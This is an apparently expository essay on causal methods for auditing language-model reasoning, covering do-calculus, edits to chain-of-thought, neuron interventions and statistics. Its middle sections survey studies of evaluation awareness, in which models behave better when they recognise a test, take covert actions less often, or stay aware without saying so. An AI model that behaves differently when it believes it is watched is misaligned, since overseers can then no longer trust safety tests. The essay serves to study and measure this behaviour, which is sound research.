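Let Q be the question, R the full reasoning, T the summary that the provider returns and Y the answer. The causal graph has the arrows Q → R, Q → Y, R → Y and R → T. There is no arrow from T to Y, because the model that answers never receives the summary. The graph assumes that the summariser works only from the reasoning.

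The rules apply to any sets of variables X, Y, Z and W in a causal graph. Each has a condition about blocked paths, in the same sense as for the back-door criterion. The first rule says when an observation is irrelevant:

P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w)

This holds if X and W block every path between Z and Y once the arrows into X are gone. In the example, P(y | q, r, t) = P(y | q, r), so if the log already contains the question and the full reasoning, the summary adds no information about the answer.

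The second rule says when observing a variable is as good as setting it:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w)

This requires X and W to block every path between Z and Y once the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z are removed. Only back-door paths from Z can then remain. In the example, P(y | q, do(r)) = P(y | q, r), the earlier result about holding the full prefix fixed.

The third rule says when an intervention has no effect:

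P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w)

Here X and W must block every path between Z and Y once we remove the arrows into X and into any member of Z that doesn't affect W. In the example, P(y | q, do(t)) = P(y | q). Rewriting the summary can't change the answer, even though the summary may predict it very well.

In 2006, Huang, Valtorta, Shpitser and Pearl proved that the rules are complete, which means that if no sequence of them removes every do( ), the graph and the observed data don't determine the effect.

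Logs of raw reasoning can therefore support causal claims through the second rule if they contain enough runs with the same earlier text. We can't apply the rule to logs of summaries, because it requires R and they contain only T. A line missing from the summary could have produced both step 3 and the answer B, just as an earlier step could if the log omitted it.

### The front-door formula

The front-door formula is a well-known product of these rules. It can recover the effect of X on Y even when nobody has recorded a confounder of the two, as long as there is a suitable mediator M:

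P(y | do(x)) = sum over m of P(m | x) × [sum over x′ of P(y | m, x′) P(x′)]

The first factor is the effect of X on M. The part in brackets is the effect of M on Y, from back-door adjustment for X. The formula has three conditions:

1. X affects Y only through M.
2. No back-door path between X and M is open.
3. X blocks every back-door path between M and Y.

The log must also contain every combination of X and M.

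The derivation starts by splitting the effect over the values of M:

P(y | do(x)) = sum over m of P(y | do(x), m) P(m | do(x))

The second rule lets us replace P(m | do(x)) with P(m | x). It also lets us treat m in the other factor as set rather than observed, which gives P(y | do(x), do(m)). The third rule then removes do(x), because X affects Y only through M, which is now fixed. This leaves P(y | do(m)), which back-door adjustment turns into the part in brackets.

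The formula's three conditions can all fail in chat logs. Some users include a suggested answer with their question. Let X be the suggestion, M the model's reasoning and Y its answer. The suggestion stays in the prefix while the model answers, so it can affect the answer directly, which violates the first condition. Users may also suggest answers more often on certain kinds of question that the log doesn't identify. The kind of question also affects the reasoning, which violates the other two conditions.

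The direct route is enough to make the formula fail. Suppose that half of users add a suggestion at random, so there is no confounder at all, and that the log gives these invented results:

| Suggestion | Reasoning supports it | Share of runs with that prompt | Model gives the suggested answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 75% | 10% |
| No | Yes | 25% | 60% |
| Yes | No | 50% | 40% |
| Yes | Yes | 50% | 90% |

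In the rows without a suggestion, the "suggested answer" is the one that the other users suggested.

The model gives the suggested answer in 65% of runs with the suggestion and 22.5% of runs without it. Since the suggestion was assigned at random, its true effect is 42.5 percentage points. The bracketed part of the front-door formula is 0.75 when the reasoning supports the suggestion and 0.25 when it doesn't. The formula then gives 50% with the suggestion and 37.5% without it, an effect of 12.5 points. The remaining 30 points are the direct effect, which the formula assumes is zero.

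The same problem affects any ordinary chain of thought, because the question is always in the prefix. A developer could remove the direct route from question to answer by having one call write the reasoning and a second call answer from that reasoning alone. But the developer could then edit the reasoning between the two calls and test its effect on the answer without the formula.

Somov and colleagues cite the front-door criterion in *Breaking the Chain*, where they edited checklists and other intermediate text. They say the final decision depends on both the input and the intermediate text, and call this a front-door structure, but the criterion rules out a direct effect of the input on the decision. The mistake doesn't affect their results, because they set the intermediate text themselves and could measure P(y | x, do(m)) without the front-door formula.

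### Which claims each kind of access supports

The table assumes that the auditor runs enough repetitions to separate an effect from sampling noise.

| Access | A claim it can support | A claim it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Logs with summaries | Runs whose summary includes step 3 answer B more often | Step 3 made B more likely |
| Logs with full reasoning | Step 3 made B more likely than another step the model sometimes writes after the same text | The effect of a step that never appears in the log |
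| Input only | The hint, or a premise, changed the answer | The hint worked through the reasoning, or step 3 mattered |
| Input and full reasoning prefill | Replacing step 3 changed the answer, or part of the hint's effect passed through the reasoning | The network had settled on B before it wrote any reasoning |
| Open weights | Changing particular activations changed the answer | The same activations matter on prompts the auditor hasn't tested |

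If a developer can prefill only the visible reply, the experiment tests how that text affects the answer, and hidden reasoning may affect the answer separately.

An outside auditor would need the provider's help to test the explanation "The model answered B because of step 3" on a current closed model. The provider has the raw reasoning and the weights, so it could run the edits itself and publish the rates, or give the auditor supervised access.

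## The assumptions an audit needs and how to check them

An auditor with full access can edit a step, patch an activation and rerun the model, but the result supports an explanation only under certain assumptions. Causal researchers call these identification assumptions, because they let a measured difference identify a particular effect. In the pens example, changing £8 to £6 can show whether the model uses the total, but only if the edit doesn't also make the model rely less on the whole passage.

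Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested rather than in ordinary use, is a useful case because nearly all of these assumptions can fail in it. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* that the term refers to how sensitive a model's outputs are to signs of a test, and that this sensitivity isn't evidence of consciousness. If models behave better when they recognise a test, safety tests will overstate how well they behave elsewhere.

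### Transcripts that mention a test

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a request looks like a test. An auditor could compare the transcripts that mention a test with those that don't, but this is conditioning, and any difference could have several causes. For example, an implausible request might lead a model to mention a test and also to refuse. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that evaluation awareness in one family of scenarios depended on how plausible the task was. Longer reasoning also gives a model more room to mention a test and to reconsider a bad decision.

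*Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, reports both an observed comparison and an intervention. In the observed comparison, runs that mentioned a test were somewhat less biased than other runs. In the intervention, the researchers began every prompt with a note saying the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. The note made almost all the models mention a test more often and reduced their bias, often by a lot.

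As with an inserted hint, no confounder can explain the note's effect. But the note may also have worked as an instruction to behave well, and so changed more than the model's awareness. The researchers argue that hidden awareness is unlikely to have driven the original bias, because a model that already knew about the test wouldn't respond to the note. That holds only if the model was already certain, since a model that half suspected it was being tested could still respond when the prompt confirmed it.

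OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, instead intervened on the models' reasoning in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They were studying training meant to stop models from acting covertly, for example by hiding their intentions. The models often referred to the test in their reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that in these experiments, reasoning about being in a test made covert actions less common. Baek and colleagues add that removing this awareness reliably increased misbehaviour.

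Mentions of a test became more common during reinforcement learning, even when the training was only meant to improve capabilities. If training makes a model better at recognising tests, and recognising a test makes it behave better, then awareness of being tested mediates the effect of training on behaviour. Some of the improvement may then disappear in ordinary use. A developer would want to know the controlled direct effect of the training, with awareness held at zero. Removing the written mentions estimates this effect only if the model has no awareness that it leaves unwritten.

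### Steering awareness without steering refusal

An edit should directly change only the variable that the explanation is about. This is hard to ensure with steering, which adds or subtracts a direction in a network's activations while the model runs. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes an early use of steering to make open models more or less aware that they are being tested.

According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a similar way, by suppressing features that had become more prominent during alignment training. When the company suppressed features for fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more. The model may have behaved well before because it suspected a test. But features like these could also make a model wary of a suspicious request from a real user, and suppressing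 them would then increase misbehaviour even if awareness of being tested had no effect.

Baek and colleagues ran into a related problem in an experiment on GPT-OSS-20B. Steering with features related to scheming made the model more sensitive to signs of a test, but steering with features related to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, increased its sensitivity about as much. The experiment therefore gave no reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

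In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate awareness from refusal by working with individual neurons instead of a steering direction. A neuron here is a number, computed inside a layer, that controls how strongly the layer pushes the residual stream in one fixed direction.

Researchers gave harmful requests to QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, and found the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the same reasoning. They then held those neurons at their average level for text that didn't mention a test. In QwQ-32B and three versions of another model, OLMo 3, holding 5,000 of about 1.8 million neurons reduced the share of runs that mentioned a test from between 13% and 52% to 1.4% or less. Holding the same number of random neurons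 in the same layers had little effect.

Holding the neurons also made QwQ-32B refuse less often, but the drop in mentions of a test doesn't seem to be the main reason. Holding 1,000 neurons made mentions much rarer but left refusals about the same. As more neurons were held, refusals kept falling even though mentions were already close to zero. On questions where the model hadn't mentioned a test before the intervention, holding 30,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%, while holding random neurons lowered it to 54.5%.

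To measure the overlap with refusal, the researchers repeated the intervention but preserved each layer's output along a direction associated with refusing. Mentions of a test stayed rare, while about half of the lost refusals came back. The researchers divided the overall fall in refusals between three routes:

| Route from the neurons to refusal | Share of the fall |
|---|---|
| Loss of written mentions | 4–10% |
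| Loss of unwritten awareness, and other internal changes | 39–47% |
| Loss of the neurons' direct push towards refusal | 48–57% |

The share for written mentions is an upper limit because the runs in that group also lost unwritten awareness. The confidence intervals for this share include zero. The researchers got the share for the direct push by comparing the two versions of the intervention, which differ only in whether they preserve the refusal component.

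But the direct push may not be a side effect. These neurons might respond to signs of a test, and their push towards refusal might be how awareness makes the model refuse. Preserving the push would bring refusals back in that case too. The experiment shows that awareness and refusal share neurons, but not whether awareness leads to refusal through them.

A further experiment could help to settle this by comparing how hard the neurons push towards refusal when signs of a test are present and when they are absent. Feng and colleagues also tested QwQ-32B on a benchmark with eight such signs, which researchers can switch on or off. The model showed awareness of the test in 18.7% of runs with all eight on and 1.0% with all eight off. If the neurons push harder towards refusal when the signs are on, part of that push is an effect of recognising the test.

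The researchers' other measurements show why it is worth checking what else an edit changes. Holding 1,000 neurons made the words "test" and "testing" rare in the model's reasoning, but it also made "boundaries" and "safeguards" rare, and a model might use those words when refusing for any reason. The researchers also used a probe to measure awareness that the model did not write down. The probe's score on the prompts fell by 1.98 when they held 30,000 chosen neurons and by 1.07 when they held 30,000 random ones, so more than half of the drop was not specific to the chosen neurons.

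### Whether the other mechanisms stay the same

Modularity, also called autonomy, requires that an intervention replace one mechanism and leave the others unchanged. A text edit automatically meets this requirement at the level of tokens and activations, because the weights don't change. But an explanation usually describes a larger mechanism, such as "the model multiplies the number of packs by the price", and an edit may cause the model to use a different one.

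Suppose an auditor changes step 1 of the pens example to "twelve pens make three packs". The model may detect the error and start again from the question. To check whether it still multiplies the written numbers, the auditor can also change the price in step 2 from £2 to £3. A model that multiplies the edited numbers should answer C (£9). If it answers B, it has probably started again from the question, and the edit to step 1 does not test the mechanism in the explanation.

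Retraining a model is much riskier in this respect because it can change any of the weights. Baek and colleagues trained four models to be more sycophantic. Three of them became significantly better at distinguishing text in the style of AI researchers from text in the style of ordinary users, which was the study's measure of evaluation awareness. The researchers checked that the training caused little misalignment, but the training might also have made the models more sensitive to writing style in general. They could test this by asking the models to distinguish two styles unrelated to evaluation, such as legal and medical writing.

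### Different wordings and different kinds of awareness

An auditor who reports a single effect of telling a model that it is in a test assumes that every reasonable way of telling it has the same effect, an assumption called consistency. Suppose four wordings of the same note change a model's refusal rate by 20, 18, 2 and −15 percentage points. The average is about 6 points, which describes none of them. The auditor should write several versions before seeing any results, assign them to runs at random, and report each effect separately.

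Instructions can also fail to set the variable. Baek and colleagues told models in the system prompt that they were in ordinary use, but the models still classed between 15% and 55% of the conversations as evaluations. The models did this more often when the text was in the style of AI researchers. An auditor who relied on the instruction to remove evaluation awareness would still have some in both groups of runs being compared.

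If different wordings have different effects, the variable may be too coarse. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separated two kinds of remark in Qwen3-32B's reasoning. In some runs, the model wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, and in others that the user was testing its boundaries. Compliance with requests was 24 to 46 percentage points higher with the remarks about ability. If an auditor counted both as "awareness", the apparent effect would depend on the mix of remarks in the sample.

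This comparison is observational, and some requests may prompt both a remark about boundaries and a refusal. The researchers also intervened by prefilling the reasoning. If an auditor inserts each kind of remark into the same prefix, the request can't explain a difference in compliance.

Variables inside the network raise the same problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) cites work by Leask and colleagues on sparse autoencoders of different sizes. About a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data, and some features of the larger one split into combinations of other features. A claim that one feature caused an answer may therefore depend on the size of autoencoder the researcher chose. Repeating the experiment with another size would test whether it does.

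### A path that the graph leaves out

Editing the written mentions of a test removes the effect of awareness only if awareness has no other path to behaviour. Montoya, Haskins and Adams tested this in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, using models that had learned to use Python type hints (optional labels in code) more often when a prompt looked like a test.

The researchers resampled the reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. If awareness of a test affected the models' use of type hints only through these mentions, the models would then have used type hints equally often in both kinds of prompt. But a gap of 7.0 percentage points remained in a Nemotron model and 65.3 points in a smaller Qwen3.5 model. The researchers had deliberately given the models this habit, so the experiment shows that awareness can bypass the written reasoning,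 but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary models. A few mentions may also have been too indirect to detect.

An auditor can check other graphs the same way, by blocking every path in the graph and checking whether any effect remains. If one does, either the graph is missing a path or the block was incomplete. If none remains, the graph passes the test, although two missing paths with opposite effects could still cancel out.

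### Networks pushed too far

An edit that takes the network far from normal operation may only show how the network fails. When Heidari and colleagues steered Qwen3-32B strongly, some combinations of layer and strength produced empty replies. They marked these on their charts and left them out of the averages. This is reasonable if the averages are only meant to describe non-empty replies, but it selects runs by something that happened after the intervention. If steering tends to produce empty replies on the prompts where it would otherwise have had the largest effect, the remaining runs will understate that effect. Reporting the number of failures for each setting lets readers judge how serious the problem is.

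On-policy text is one way to stay close to normal operation. For activations, the auditor can start with small changes and check whether the model can still do unrelated work. Feng and colleagues ran this check on three general benchmarks:

| Benchmark | QwQ-32B, no intervention | 30,000 neurons held |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 66.0% | 67.3% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 84.0% | 83.9% |
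| IFEval (following instructions) | 86.7% | 86.2% |

The intervention clearly didn't severely impair the model, but each figure comes from two runs through about 100 questions, so a loss of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

### What the outcome measure counts

Many audits use another language model to judge the outcome, and the result can depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Heidari and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score how clearly a model's reply showed awareness of being tested. On a scale from 0 to 3, it scored about 3% to 6% of replies from the trained versions of OLMo 3 above zero. When the scale ran from 0 to 100, it scored about 57% to 67% of the same replies above zero, and most of those scores were near the top of the scale. The judge was instructed to choose the lower category when unsure on the shorter scale, but that seems unlikely to fully explain such a large difference.

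An audit could therefore report that awareness is rare or common without any change in the model. People could label a random sample of the replies to show which scale is closer to the intended meaning. It would also help to include borderline cases, since two judges can agree on the easy ones and still measure different things.

The auditor should also work out how the measure would score a malfunction. In one of the benchmarks Feng and colleagues used, the judge counted an unrelated reply as a refusal, so a broken model would seem to refuse more often. Holding the neurons lowered the refusal rate, so broken replies can't explain the drop. If it had raised the rate, the researchers would have needed to rule out broken replies.

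*Value Leakage* warns that summaries of a closed model's reasoning can also omit mentions of a test, so a fall in mentions could reflect a change in what the summariser includes.

### Other prompts and models

Heidari and colleagues cite two studies with conflicting findings on how much evaluation awareness affects model behaviour. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that written awareness of being tested had little effect on how open reasoning models behaved. According to Jonnalagadda (2026), they inserted sentences about a test partway through the models' reasoning or removed them. Aranguri and Bloom found that awareness made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on one safety benchmark.

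Both findings could be correct, since the studies used different models and prompts. Neither supports a general claim that awareness does or doesn't make models safer. Jonnalagadda also points out that editing the reasoning doesn't show what happens when the prompt itself refers to an evaluation, which is a different intervention.

Parts of a single study can also generalise to different degrees. The neurons that Feng and colleagues found using one set of harmful tasks also suppressed mentions of a test on other benchmarks. The method worked on OLMo 3 too, once they had identified that model's own neurons. But they traced the routes from neurons to refusal only in QwQ-32B, so we have much less reason to expect the same shares in other models. To test whether a result carries over, an auditor should choose the new prompts and models, and state the expected result, before running anything.

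### Do interpretability papers state their assumptions?

Lin and Liu examined how often interpretability researchers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. They began with ten hand-picked papers on circuits (groups of network components that together perform a task), sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. One person assessed all ten. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. None included a test that could have shown an assumption to be false, and three partly analysed what would happen if an assumption failed.

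Five of the papers treated a validation metric as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions needed to connect the two, and three more did so in part. A validation metric, such as interchange intervention accuracy, measures how well an explanation fits. A good fit isn't enough to support a causal claim if other explanations would fit equally well. For example, flexible translations matched untrained networks.

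Lin and Liu also report that none of the papers in a larger set of 30 had a section on assumptions, and they call this their robust finding. But the two assessors read only the titles, abstracts and details such as the venue. An abstract wouldn't normally reveal whether a paper has such a section, so this result is almost no evidence about the main texts. The assessors also agreed only weakly on how far the papers disclosed their assumptions (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The ten papers are better evidence, but Lin and Liu acknowledge that a small, hand-picked sample can't show how common the problem is.

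Their proposed remedy is for authors to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. If it is, name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in the main text, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it fails, or a description of the evidence that would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the key assumptions were false.

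One objection is that interpretability is engineering, and a tool can be useful even if nobody knows why it works. Lin and Liu reply that the rule applies only to papers that make causal claims, so authors can avoid it by describing their results in non-causal terms. That seems fair, though it may encourage some authors to change their wording and leave readers to infer the same causal claim.

The proposal doesn't impose a particular causal theory, and an experiment relies on its assumptions whether or not researchers write them down. The objection that the field is too young for formal requirements is therefore less serious than the worry that researchers would paste in the same list every time. Lin and Liu suggest that reviewers should distinguish real assumptions and tests from a routine checklist, but reviewers would need the time and knowledge to do it.

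Feng and colleagues give a good example of how to state assumptions. They explain that a fall in their probe's score shows reduced awareness only if the probe measures awareness and the network represents awareness linearly. A reader who doubts either condition knows what to test. Authors can't list assumptions they haven't thought of, but a specific list makes it easier for readers to notice what is missing.

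### A checklist for auditors

1. **Target:** Run a control edit of the same size, and measure what else the edit changes.
2. **Other mechanisms:** Change a second input, and check that the model responds to it as the explanation predicts.
3. **Wording:** Write several versions of the edit in advance, and report the effect of each.
4. **Paths:** Block every path in the graph, and look for an effect that remains.
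5. **Grain:** Split the variable into its likely parts, and intervene on them separately.
6. **Normal operation:** Start with small or on-policy edits, test unrelated abilities, and count failed runs.
7. **Outcome:** Compare the judge's scores with human labels, and find out how it scores a broken reply.
8. **Scope:** Repeat the audit on prompts and models that played no part in its design.

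## What a changed or unchanged answer shows

If an auditor changes £8 to £6 in step 3 of the pens example and the model still answers B, step 3 may have had no influence on the answer. But there are three other explanations. The prefix may contain the same information somewhere else, the model may have repaired the edit in later text, or the network may have switched to a backup mechanism that it doesn't normally use. The auditor can check each of these with a further experiment:

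| Possible explanation | Further experiment | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The information is also elsewhere | Edit every copy of it at once | The answer changes |
| Later text repaired the edit | Ask for the answer straight after the edit | The answer changes |
| A backup mechanism took over | Stop the network from adapting to the edit | The answer changes |

If the answer stays the same in all three experiments, the step is much more likely to have had no influence. *Representation in large language models* (2025) similarly argues that in experiments on activations, unchanged behaviour may not show that a component plays no role, because the behaviour may have more than one sufficient cause.

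### When either step is enough

Suppose that the model adds a fourth step to the pens example, "Check: at £2 for three, twelve pens cost £8", and that it will answer B if either step gives the total as £8. The auditor edits one or both steps to say £6 and asks for the answer immediately:

| Step 3 | Step 4 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| £8 | £8 | B |
| £6 | £8 | B |
| £8 | £6 | B |
| £6 | £6 | A |

An auditor who tested one step at a time would conclude that the model uses neither step, and would have to edit both together to see that it uses them. The sufficiency half of Zhao and colleagues' score would detect this, because it involves corrupting the earlier steps before testing the later one.

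Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when it has several causes that would each have been enough to produce it. Courts often ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act, and this test fails when the harm is overdetermined. The model would still have answered B if either step 3 or step 4 had been removed on its own, so under this test neither step counts as a cause.

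*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2013) gives a definition of actual causation, first proposed in 2001, that handles such cases. In its example, two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest, and either match alone would burn the whole forest down. The definition lets us test one match under a contingency, such as the other arsonist not dropping his, as long as the contingency alone would not have prevented the fire. The fire then depends on the match being tested, so each match is a cause.

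Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, tightened the rule so that we may hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. The second match did fall, so changing the first one alone would not have changed the outcome. The cause is the two matches together, and each match is part of it. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) works through a fire with the same structure and assigns each part a responsibility of 1/2, because two events would have had to be different to change the outcome.

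The two definitions differ on whether step 3 is a cause or part of one, but both rely on the last row of the table. An auditor with that row can report that the answer depended jointly on steps 3 and 4, which is clearer than either label.

Finding the right combination can take many tests. A chain of 144 sentences, the average length in *Thought Anchors*, has 10,296 pairs. Editing every statement of the same quantity together takes fewer tests. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, discusses the same problem for components of a network and suggests a greedy search, which builds up a set one component at a time. But a greedy search can miss perfect redundancy, because no single edit has an effect that could guide the first choice. Mueller also suggests activating a component where it is inactive, as well as removing it where it is active, which avoids this problem. In the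 pens example, the auditor would insert step 3 into a prefix that contains neither step and check whether B becomes more likely.

### Backup mechanisms

A different case arises when one cause pre-empts another. In a standard example that Halpern discusses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. Her throw is clearly the cause, even though the bottle would have broken without it. Halpern's definition gets this right by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. With that fixed, the bottle would not have broken if Suzy hadn't thrown.

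Language models contain something similar. Their attention layers bring in information from earlier positions. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one of these layers, overwriting its output to remove its contribution, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and might be expected to encourage backups.

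*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examined individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. Many heads in later layers showed partial self-repair. Some of these heads were in the last layer, so the repair can't always come from a later layer taking over.

When a model has a backup for a component, Mueller says that ablation will reveal the main component, and that the backup appears only once the main component is gone. But if the backup fully made up for the loss, ablation would not reveal the main component either. Mueller also noted in 2024 that researchers had found backups in large language models but had not yet found groups of components that redundantly produce the same effect at the same time.

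### Two copies of the same number

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (Brown University, 2026) looked for redundancy in written reasoning. They had GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers. To add 111 and 435, the model writes 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. It states the sum twice more before replying. The researchers put 256 additions into this fixed format, changed a digit, and checked whether the next number matched the edit.

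Across five kinds of step, it did so 39.3% of the time on average. But the number 511 appears twice, as the result of one sum and the start of the next, and the model's next result depended heavily on whether the two copies agreed:

| Edited text | Next result matched the edit |
|---|---|
| First 511 | 9.4% |
| Second 511 | 21.1% |
| Both | 100% |

The final sum was stated twice. Editing only the second statement never changed the reply, while editing both changed it 99.2% of the time.

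When the copies disagreed, the model usually went with the original number, whichever copy the researchers had edited, so it must have had some other way to tell which was right, such as the earlier working or the question. Kang and colleagues suggest that it works out what the intermediate result has to be from the original numbers and their sum, and they call this a clear case of justification. That seems too strong, because when both copies were 611, the model followed them every time, even though the question still implied 511. The model seems to use the question to settle conflicts between the copies, but this doesn't show that it ignores the copies when they agree.

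The study also let the model continue freely after an edit. The researchers sorted 60 continuations by hand, and another language model, acting as a judge, sorted all 3,072:

| What the model did | By hand | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Added an unneeded step that led back to the right answer | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Continued with the error, then gave the right answer anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |
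| Followed the error to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |

The judge's figures are probably a better estimate of how common each response is, because the 60 continuations came from only five additions. By those figures, the final answer was right in 88% of runs, although in most of them the model had visibly reacted to the edit.

To test for a backup mechanism, Kang and colleagues stopped the network from adjusting its attention pattern, which is how strongly each position draws on each earlier one. They recorded the patterns from unedited runs of 20 other additions and imposed them on runs in which they had edited the second 511. The next result matched the edit 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when the network could adjust its attention. With patterns recorded from edited runs, the match rate was 14.7%, so imposing a pattern doesn't raise the rate by itself.

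This is close to what Halpern's definition requires, because it holds the backup at its normal-run setting and then tests the main route. The result suggests that the model normally relies on the second 511 far more than the text edit alone implied. However, it comes from one step of one simple task, and the pattern was weaker at most other steps.

The researchers also patched the edited number into one layer at a time. Patches in the middle layers (5 to 19) mostly produced the predicted result, but earlier patches mostly didn't, perhaps because more layers remained in which the network could detect the inconsistency. In Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's lookup tasks, text edits had worked more often than patches. An auditor therefore can't assume that a text edit gives an upper limit on how much the model relies on a step.

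### Content or disruption

A changed answer is also ambiguous. The model may have used the new content of the step, or the edit may have disrupted its reasoning. Suppose that the auditor makes three edits to the pens example, restarts the model many times after each, and gets these invented results:

| Text after the edit | A (£6) | B (£8) | C (£9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2% | 96% | 2% |
| "Four packs cost £6" | 52% | 40% | 8% |
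| "The price of four packs is £8" | 3% | 94% | 3% |
| A wrong sum about pencils, elsewhere | 5% | 90% | 5% |

The £6 edit should shift answers to option A. Disruption alone would probably spread answers over both wrong options, but A gains 50 points and C only 6. Rewording the step without changing its meaning barely moves B, so the effect doesn't come from merely replacing the sentence. The pencil error, an irrelevant mistake, raises A by 3 points, so about 47 of the 50 points are due to the total given in step 3.

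A shift to the predicted answer is convincing only if disruption alone wouldn't cause it. If the model tends to fall back on the first option, A would become more likely after any disruption. The auditor can check for this by changing the total to £9, which should make C more likely instead. Edits that preserve meaning can also mislead. For example, von Recum and colleagues' paraphrases removed the model's expressions of doubt.

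For activations, the random-position and random-neuron controls described earlier serve the same purpose. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows that a random-neuron control may not be enough. In one experiment, a small Qwen model chose between two options for the capital of a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the correct option's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The answer depended on these neurons, but their activity was nearly the same for every question, so there was no sign that they held information about a particular capital.

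Yavuz also used two-part riddles, including one whose correct answer is Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*. Copying the activity of 12 neurons from a run about the film's hero, Simba, made the model favour Simba instead. This kind of patch reversed the model's preference in 28 of 32 cases across three models, while patching random neurons never did. But patching the same neurons from an unrelated riddle typically removed 85% to 92% of the correct answer's lead, which means much of the effect was disruption. The matching patch also raised the score of the predicted wrong answer, which is better evidence that the copied content mattered.

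Even a content-specific effect doesn't show that the chosen group of neurons is the only one that can produce it. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons and found that, in 17 of the 28 reversals, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse the preference. This was more common when the model had been less confident, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for confidence after seeing some of the results.

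### Baselines and uncertainty

Suppose an auditor has one recorded run for each of 200 questions. The auditor restarts each run twice, once from the original step and once from an edited one, and compares each new answer with the recorded one. The answer changes in 12% of the unedited reruns and 30% of the edited ones. The effect of the edit is the difference, 18 percentage points.

If we treat the two sets of reruns as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the excess is about 10 to 26 points. But they aren't independent, because each question appears in both sets and some questions are unstable whatever the auditor does. A paired comparison takes this into account:

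| | Edited rerun: same answer | Edited rerun: changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Unedited rerun: same answer** | 134 | 42 |
| **Unedited rerun: changed answer** | 6 | 18 |

The 152 questions on which both reruns agree add nothing to the difference. The other 48 give (42 − 6)/200, which is again 18 points, but the interval narrows to about 12 to 24.

Testing more questions usually matters more than rerunning each one more times. Rerunning one question 200 times gives a precise estimate for that question but almost no information about others.

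A finding of no effect also needs a confidence interval. If none of 20 edited reruns changes the answer, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 14% (the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit).

A baseline is useful even when the model always picks its most probable token, because rounding errors can vary with how the computer groups its calculations. Yavuz included an unmodified run in every batch for comparison.

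### Tests that adapt to their results

The intervals above assume that the auditor chose the number of runs beforehand. But auditors often look at results as they arrive, stop when the answer seems clear, and try more of whichever edits have worked. Checking an ordinary interval repeatedly and stopping when the result is favourable raises the chance of a false finding above the stated 5%.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, a paper from July, adapts statistical methods for this situation to experiments on neural networks. The auditor first defines the quantity to be estimated:

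θ = E[Y(X, I)]

Here X is an input drawn from a stated population, I is an intervention drawn from a stated set with stated probabilities, and Y is a score between 0 and 1, such as whether the answer changed. Choosing milder or stronger interventions changes θ, so two audits that report "the effect of editing a step" may be estimating different quantities.

For a fixed number of runs n, a margin of error ε and an error probability δ, the paper uses a standard bound:

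n ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

A margin of five points with 95% confidence needs 738 runs. To allow for checking after every run, Asiaee replaces the single interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value. The simplest version needs about 4,200 runs for the same margin. In Asiaee's experiments, a more elaborate version that exploits low variance in the scores reduced the number of runs by a factor of 10 to 30.

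The method also lets the auditor focus on suspected weaknesses without biasing the estimate. Suppose a chain has ten steps, and editing one of them changes the answer 80% of the time, compared with 10% for each of the others. The average over all ten is 17%. An auditor who notices the sensitive step might use half of the runs on it and spread the rest evenly over all ten, which would raise the raw average to 48.5%.

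To correct this, the auditor multiplies each score by the step's intended probability divided by the probability actually used. The sensitive step gets a weight of 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18, and each of the others gets 0.1/0.05, or 2. The weighted average is 17% again. No weight can exceed 2 because half of the runs still follow the original plan. This limit stops a few runs from dominating the result.

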